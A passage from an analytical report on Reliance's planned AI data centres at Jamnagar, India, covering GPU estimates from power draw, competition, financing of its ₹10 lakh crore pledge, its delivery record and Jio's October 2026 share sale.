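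The number of actual chips can be roughly estimated from the electricity supply. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and a full rack draws roughly 140 kW. If all 120 MW went to the racks, it would power about 860 racks, or 62,000 GPUs. If a fifth went to cooling and other equipment, the total would be about 49,000 GPUs. Reliance's figure of 200,000 would then mean that each GB300 is equivalent to three or four H100s, which is plausible for inference.

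The same method gives between 18,000 and 23,000 GPUs for the 44 MW that Srikanth described in October. The 44 MW is probably for the first fleet, because it is 37% of 120 MW and 75,000 is nearly the same share of 200,000.

| | Estimated GPUs | H100 equivalents for inference |
|---|---|---|
| 44 MW, probably Reliance's first fleet | 18,000–23,000 | more than 75,000 |
| Reliance's full 120 MW | 49,000–62,000 | more than 200,000 |
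| IndiaAI pool, early 2026 | 38,000 | about 38,000, if the average chip matches an H100 |

Reliance's first fleet would therefore have about half as many chips as the government's pool but roughly twice its inference capacity. At 120 MW, Reliance would have more than five times the pool's capacity. The pool may have grown since early 2026, and the comparison uses a measure that Reliance chose and that favours it. Even so, one company could soon own several times as much AI compute as the government has gathered for the country's researchers and start-ups.

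Reliance would have competitors. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with Adani and Airtel as partners. Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India that December. In February 2026 the Adani group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035, and Tata's IT company, TCS, signed up OpenAI as a customer for 100 MW, with an option to expand to 1,000 MW. These are promises, as Reliance's are, but Reliance will have no monopoly if even half of this capacity is built. Start-ups can also rent GPUs abroad, as long as their data can leave India.

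The concern about private control is more convincing when it is about ownership by a small group of companies. The same companies keep appearing, and Google is working with Reliance in Jamnagar and with Adani and Airtel in Visakhapatnam. Smaller Indian cloud companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks rent out GPUs too, but they cannot easily match the conglomerates' access to land, power and cheap loans.

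The demand for sovereignty makes this problem worse. A hospital that accepts any cloud with servers in India can choose among Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several Indian companies. If the government also required the owner to be Indian, the only large suppliers left would be Reliance, Tata, Adani and perhaps a few others. Critics who want both a strict definition of "sovereign" and a competitive market have conflicting demands, at least until more Indian companies can build at this scale.

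### What Reliance owes the public

No known public rule requires Reliance to reserve capacity at Jamnagar for universities or start-ups, charge regulated prices, or serve competitors on equal terms. Jio's telecoms licence covers its network and does not make Reliance Intelligence's data centres a public utility. Data protection law governs personal information on the machines, but not who can use them. Competition law could help a customer whom Reliance unfairly refused to serve, but only if Reliance were dominant in the relevant market, which would be hard to show given the plans of Google, Microsoft and others.

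When it announced the Meta deal, Reliance Industries noted that the government treats data centres as "strategic national infrastructure". It did not mention any public duties that come with that status.

The IndiaAI pool is one model for such duties. Private companies own the GPUs in it, and Jio Platforms was one of ten that qualified in the first round in January 2025. The government decides who is eligible, pays up to 40% of the cost and has advertised an average price of about ₹65 (roughly $0.70) per GPU-hour. Reliance could offer part of Jamnagar on those terms. In return for a tax concession or a large public contract, the government could also ask Reliance to reserve a share of capacity, publish its prices and not favour its own AI services.

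Equal treatment may matter more to start-ups than the advertised price. A start-up that builds a farming assistant on Reliance's machines could compete with Reliance's own farming service, JioKrishiIQ, while paying Reliance for the computing used to produce every answer.

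## The $110 billion pledge: money, dates and record

In February 2026, Reliance pledged ₹10 lakh crore (ten trillion rupees) over seven years. The group had been announcing AI projects since 2023, so it already has a record to judge. The table shows its main promises and what was publicly known about each by 5 December 2026.

| Date | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An AI model trained on Indian languages, with Nvidia | No known public release |
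| February 2024 | JioBrain, a platform for training and running companies' AI models | Launched, but no figures on its use found |
| August 2024 | An assistant that records, transcribes and translates phone calls | Changed: Reliance showed a more capable call agent in June 2026 |
| October 2024 | A large AI data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Under way at Jamnagar, starting with 120 MW |
| August 2025 | Reliance Intelligence, to build gigawatt-scale data centres and AI services | Company formed and partners signed, but no large site known to be running |
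| February 2026 | ₹10 lakh crore over seven years | Runs until early 2033, with no known yearly schedule |
| June 2026 | The first 120 MW by the end of 2026 | Not yet due; 44 MW was under way in October |

The Indian-language model is the clearest disappointment. More than a year after the first announcement, The Federal's *Will India’s AI push outpace its readiness?* still described it as a future result of the Nvidia partnership. In the statements on AI that TelecomTalk collected up to December 2025, Mukesh Ambani never says the model is finished. Reliance may have built one for its own use, but its venture for business customers uses Meta's models.

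Another model, Hanooman, was developed mainly by a group of Indian engineering institutes and a private company, with Reliance as a backer. IMD, a Swiss business school, credits Reliance with launching it in February 2024, but the model is weak evidence of what Reliance's own engineers can do.

Ambani also seemed to change his mind about hardware. In June 2025 he told the consultancy McKinsey that Reliance "need not go into the high-risk GPU game" and should work "downstream". TelecomTalk took this to mean that Reliance would avoid capital-heavy areas such as GPUs. Two months later Ambani launched a company to build gigawatt-scale data centres and said that work at Jamnagar had already begun. He may have meant only that Reliance would not design chips, which would fit its 2024 agreement with Nvidia. If he did change his mind, the strategy was only a few months old when he pledged $110 billion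 to it.

### Will the first 120 MW be ready on time?

In June, Business Today quoted Akash Ambani as saying Reliance expected to commission the first 120 MW by the end of 2026. No November or December report on the project's progress was found, so the latest public information is from the October results call. Reliance's finance chief gave no new date for the 120 MW then, but his remarks suggest that only the 44 MW already under way will be ready by the end of the year.

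The deadline has not passed. When it does, it may be unclear whether Reliance has met it, because "commissioned" could mean that the electricity is connected, that the chips are installed or that customers are using them. Customer use is the fairest test, since Reliance says it wants to relieve a shortage of compute.

A delay of a few months would be ordinary for a project of this kind, but the scale is more doubtful. The Federal reported in 2024 that Reliance was aiming for 2,000 MW of AI data centres, and the 120 MW first phase is 6% of that. To reach 2,000 MW by early 2033, Reliance would have to add about 300 MW every year from 2027, more than twice the size of the first phase.

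### Can Reliance afford it?

The pledge averages about ₹1.43 lakh crore ($16 billion) a year. According to The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet*, Reliance has spent more than $50 billion on telecoms infrastructure since 2016 and more than $21 billion on its shops since March 2017, and has committed about $10 billion to clean energy. The AI pledge is larger than all three combined.

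The table compares the pledge's yearly average with Jio Platforms' cash flows and with the Reliance group's profit and earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). The cash flows are from the draft prospectus for Jio Platforms' share sale. The profit figure is from Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026), and the EBITDA figure is from EconoTimes' *Reliance Reports Record Quarterly Profit as Oil and Jio Lift Results* (2026).

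| | ₹ crore | Share of an average year's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly pledge | 142,857 | 100% |
| Jio's operating cash flow, year to March 2026 | 77,556 | 54% |
| Jio's cash left after investing | 33,965 | 24% |
| Jio's cash left after investing and financing | 8,546 | 6% |
| Group profit, at the rate of April–September 2026 | about 105,500 | 74% |
| Group EBITDA, at the rate of July–September 2026 | about 249,600 | 175% |

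Jio could not pay for the plan alone. The whole group could come much closer, but EBITDA overstates the cash available, because Reliance has to pay interest and taxes out of it and keep investing in its network, shops, refineries and solar farms. The pledge would take 57% of EBITDA even at the record pace of the September quarter. Prokerala's *Reliance Industries Q2 profit jumps 22 pc on strong O2C, Jio performance* (2026) gives a lower EBITDA of ₹56,616 crore for the quarter, which probably leaves out other income such as interest. The pledge would take 63% of that figure at the same pace.

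That record pace may not last. In May, The Economist warned that dearer oil would hurt Reliance's refining business, one of its main sources of cash. So far it has helped, because fuel prices rose faster than the cost of crude. EBITDA from refining and chemicals was 68% higher in the September quarter than a year earlier, and Business Standard attributes a little over 80% of the growth in the group's operating profit to this business. Reliance is starting its AI programme with unusually high oil profits, but it cannot count on them lasting until 2033.

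Reliance could also borrow, sell assets or use its partners' money. It does not appear to have said how much of the ₹10 lakh crore would come from each source, or to have named a lender for Jamnagar.

Jio has room to borrow, because its net debt is only 0.36 times its yearly EBITDA. Borrowing until net debt reached two times EBITDA would raise about ₹1.25 lakh crore, still less than the average yearly amount pledged. But Jio's outside shareholders would have good reason to object if the money went to a company in which they own no direct stake. They also have less influence on the board than before. Asia Tech Review's *Reliance Jio heads for record India IPO* reports that Meta and Google would lose their rights to nominate directors when Jio listed.

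Reliance could raise more money by selling some of its Jio shares. At Jio's opening share price in October, it could cut its stake from about 64.5% to 51% and raise about ₹1.7 lakh crore while keeping control. It has not announced such a plan, and a sale that large would probably push the price down.

Tenants could make the biggest difference to how much Reliance can build. Analysts in 2025 estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $35 billion to $60 billion in total, mostly for chips and other equipment. At that cost, $110 billion would pay for two to three gigawatts. It would pay for much more if tenants brought their own chips, as Meta probably will. A long lease to Meta should also help Reliance borrow, because a bank can lend against the rent.

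Reliance can probably afford the first few years, since the first 120 MW might cost $4 billion to $7 billion, including chips. It is much less likely to fund the whole $110 billion from its own cash. Reliance could also cut back later without announcing that it had dropped the pledge, because it has set no yearly targets.

### Returns, apps and talent

The Economist calculates that Reliance has earned less than 8% a year on its capital over the past decade, which is below its cost of capital. Big projects lower this figure while they are under construction, so the measure is a little unfair to a group that is always building. But Jio, which has been running for ten years and leads its market, earned only 10.76% on its capital in the year to March 2026, down from 12.83% two years earlier.

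The Economist describes Ambani's usual method as building lavishly, subsidising customers and bearing losses while his competitors struggle. That suits phone masts and optical fibre, which remain useful even if customers take years to arrive. A GPU may be out of date in five or six years, so Reliance would have much less time to earn back the money it spends on AI chips.

The Economist also doubts that Reliance can make software people want to use. Reliance has built shops much more successfully than shopping apps, and its streaming service is large mainly because it merged with Disney's Hotstar. Asia Tech Review notes that several of Jio's ventures have failed, and says the company has not yet earned the right to call itself an internet platform. Jio's customers use more data than Airtel's but pay less, an average of ₹214 a month compared with ₹257. Jio has had most of its customers for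 years without selling them much besides a phone connection.

Asia Tech Review's other concern is Jio's dependence on its parent. Reliance is the only distributor of Jio's prepaid plans, and its advance payments to Jio for recharge vouchers equalled 77% of Jio's operating revenue last year. The newsletter says this close relationship is probably a good thing, since Reliance also supplies capital, staff and patience. That seems right for the AI plan, which few independent telecoms companies could attempt, but Jio's AI services will depend on decisions made elsewhere in the group.

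A venture capitalist in Bangalore told The Economist that Reliance would struggle to attract the best developers, and the article suggests that a hierarchy designed for refineries may not suit them. Fierce Network's *Talent, data gaps may impact Reliance Intelligence’s AI ambitions* cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that India will have 2.3 million AI job openings by 2027 but only 1.2 million skilled people. That forecast covers the whole country, and a rich company can outbid others for the few hundred researchers it needs most, though it is harder to predict whether they would stay. Ambani has said that Reliance employs more than 1,000 scientists, but they also work on energy, materials and other subjects.

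Fierce Network refers to "industry experts" but quotes only one, Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research. He expects Reliance to struggle with India's fragmented data and with finding and keeping specialists, but says that if any company can solve the data problem, it is Reliance. According to the article, data is poorest in education, healthcare and agriculture, and Reliance has announced an AI service for each. Jio's customer records would not help much, because a farming assistant, for example, needs reliable information about soils, pests and crop prices.

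Ambani's age is another risk to the seven-year pledge. He is 69 and would be about 76 when it ends. Insiders told The Economist that the group's big decisions still go through him. He has given each of his three children a part of the business, with telecoms going to Akash. Sougata Ray of the Indian School of Business thinks the real test will come when they have to manage without their father's guidance.

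### Will there be enough customers?

The Federal warned in October 2024 that Reliance's data centres might be partly unused, because Indian farming, healthcare and manufacturing had only begun to experiment with AI. Meta's lease at Jamnagar has since weakened that argument and is the best evidence so far that a demanding customer trusts Reliance to build a data centre. But the lease is for Meta's own services, so it does not show that Indian hospitals and factories will pay for AI.

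Unpaid use may be a bigger danger than idle chips for Reliance's own 120 MW. Reliance could easily keep the chips busy by giving Jio's customers free access to its assistants, but every answer would cost it money, whereas an extra phone call on an existing network costs almost nothing. ANI's *Reliance AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ambani wants the AI business to be profitable, but he has also promised to make AI much cheaper. He can do both only if the cost of running models keeps falling or businesses pay enough to support the consumer services.

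### Jio's building record

Reliance's phone network is its best answer to the sceptics. Asia Tech Review calls the 4G rollout the fastest of any network in the world, and Jio had more than 370 million customers by 2019. Pathak expects data centres and partnerships to be the easy part for Reliance, because it has money, a network and its own energy business. The Jamnagar project also suits Reliance better than a new app does, since it is a large construction project on a site the group knows well.

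Jio has a better record of growing quickly than of meeting deadlines. Reliance acquired 4G spectrum in 2010 but, after several postponements, did not launch the network until 2016. The network then grew faster than almost anyone expected. The Jamnagar project could also finish late, as critics predict, and still succeed despite their doubts.

### The October share sale

Supporters can also point to the demand for Jio's shares. Mirza (2026), in *Jio Platforms shares debut at 21% premium to IPO price*, reports that Jio raised ₹30,213 crore in India's largest share sale. Investors bid for 22 times the shares on offer. The stock opened on 28 October at ₹1,358, up 21% from the issue price of ₹1,119, and closed that day up 27%. The New Indian Express' *Stellar Jio debut can't mask India's AI gaps* (2026) concludes that investors appear to have accepted Jio's claim to be a technology company. The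 editorial's complaint is that India has few listed companies at the centre of the AI industry.

The sale did little to pay for AI. It raised about 3% of the pledged amount, and in the draft prospectus Jio set aside the proceeds for repaying its network company's loans and for "general corporate purposes". Asia Tech Review, which expected the sale to raise about ₹37,700 crore, put the loan repayments at ₹27,500 crore and guessed that much of the rest would go to AI. The sale raised less than that estimate, so if Jio repaid ₹27,500 crore, it had less than ₹3,000 crore left. Repaying debt does make it easier for Jio to borrow later.

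The demand for the shares is also weak evidence about Reliance's deadlines, because investors were buying a telecoms company. In *Jio's Blockbuster Debut*, Sunny K S (2026) attributes its appeal mainly to the chance to sell customers better phone plans, home broadband and business services. According to Prokerala's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026), the brokerage Nomura recommended the shares because it expects Jio to keep raising its prices. Another brokerage, Motilal Oswal, expects steady capital spending to leave Jio with more cash than debt by the end of the 2029 financial year, and with ₹1.46 lakh crore of free cash between the 2026 and 2029 financial years. That sum is about one average year of spending under the AI pledge. Investors who accepted this forecast were assuming that Jio would not pay for much of Jamnagar.

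Investors were also less enthusiastic than the headline numbers suggest. Institutions bid for 70 times their share of the offer, but small investors bid for less than three times theirs. Bidders who expect to get only a fraction of what they request have reason to request more. Jio sold less than 3% of the company, so few shares were available to anyone who missed out.

Much of the first-day gain came from a low issue price. In June, Asia Tech Review expected the sale to value Jio at about ₹13 lakh crore, but the final price valued it at only ₹10.3 lakh crore. At the opening share price, Jio was worth ₹12.5 lakh crore, still below the June estimate. Nomura and Motilal Oswal rated the shares a "buy", with target prices of ₹1,340 and ₹1,350, and the stock opened above both targets.
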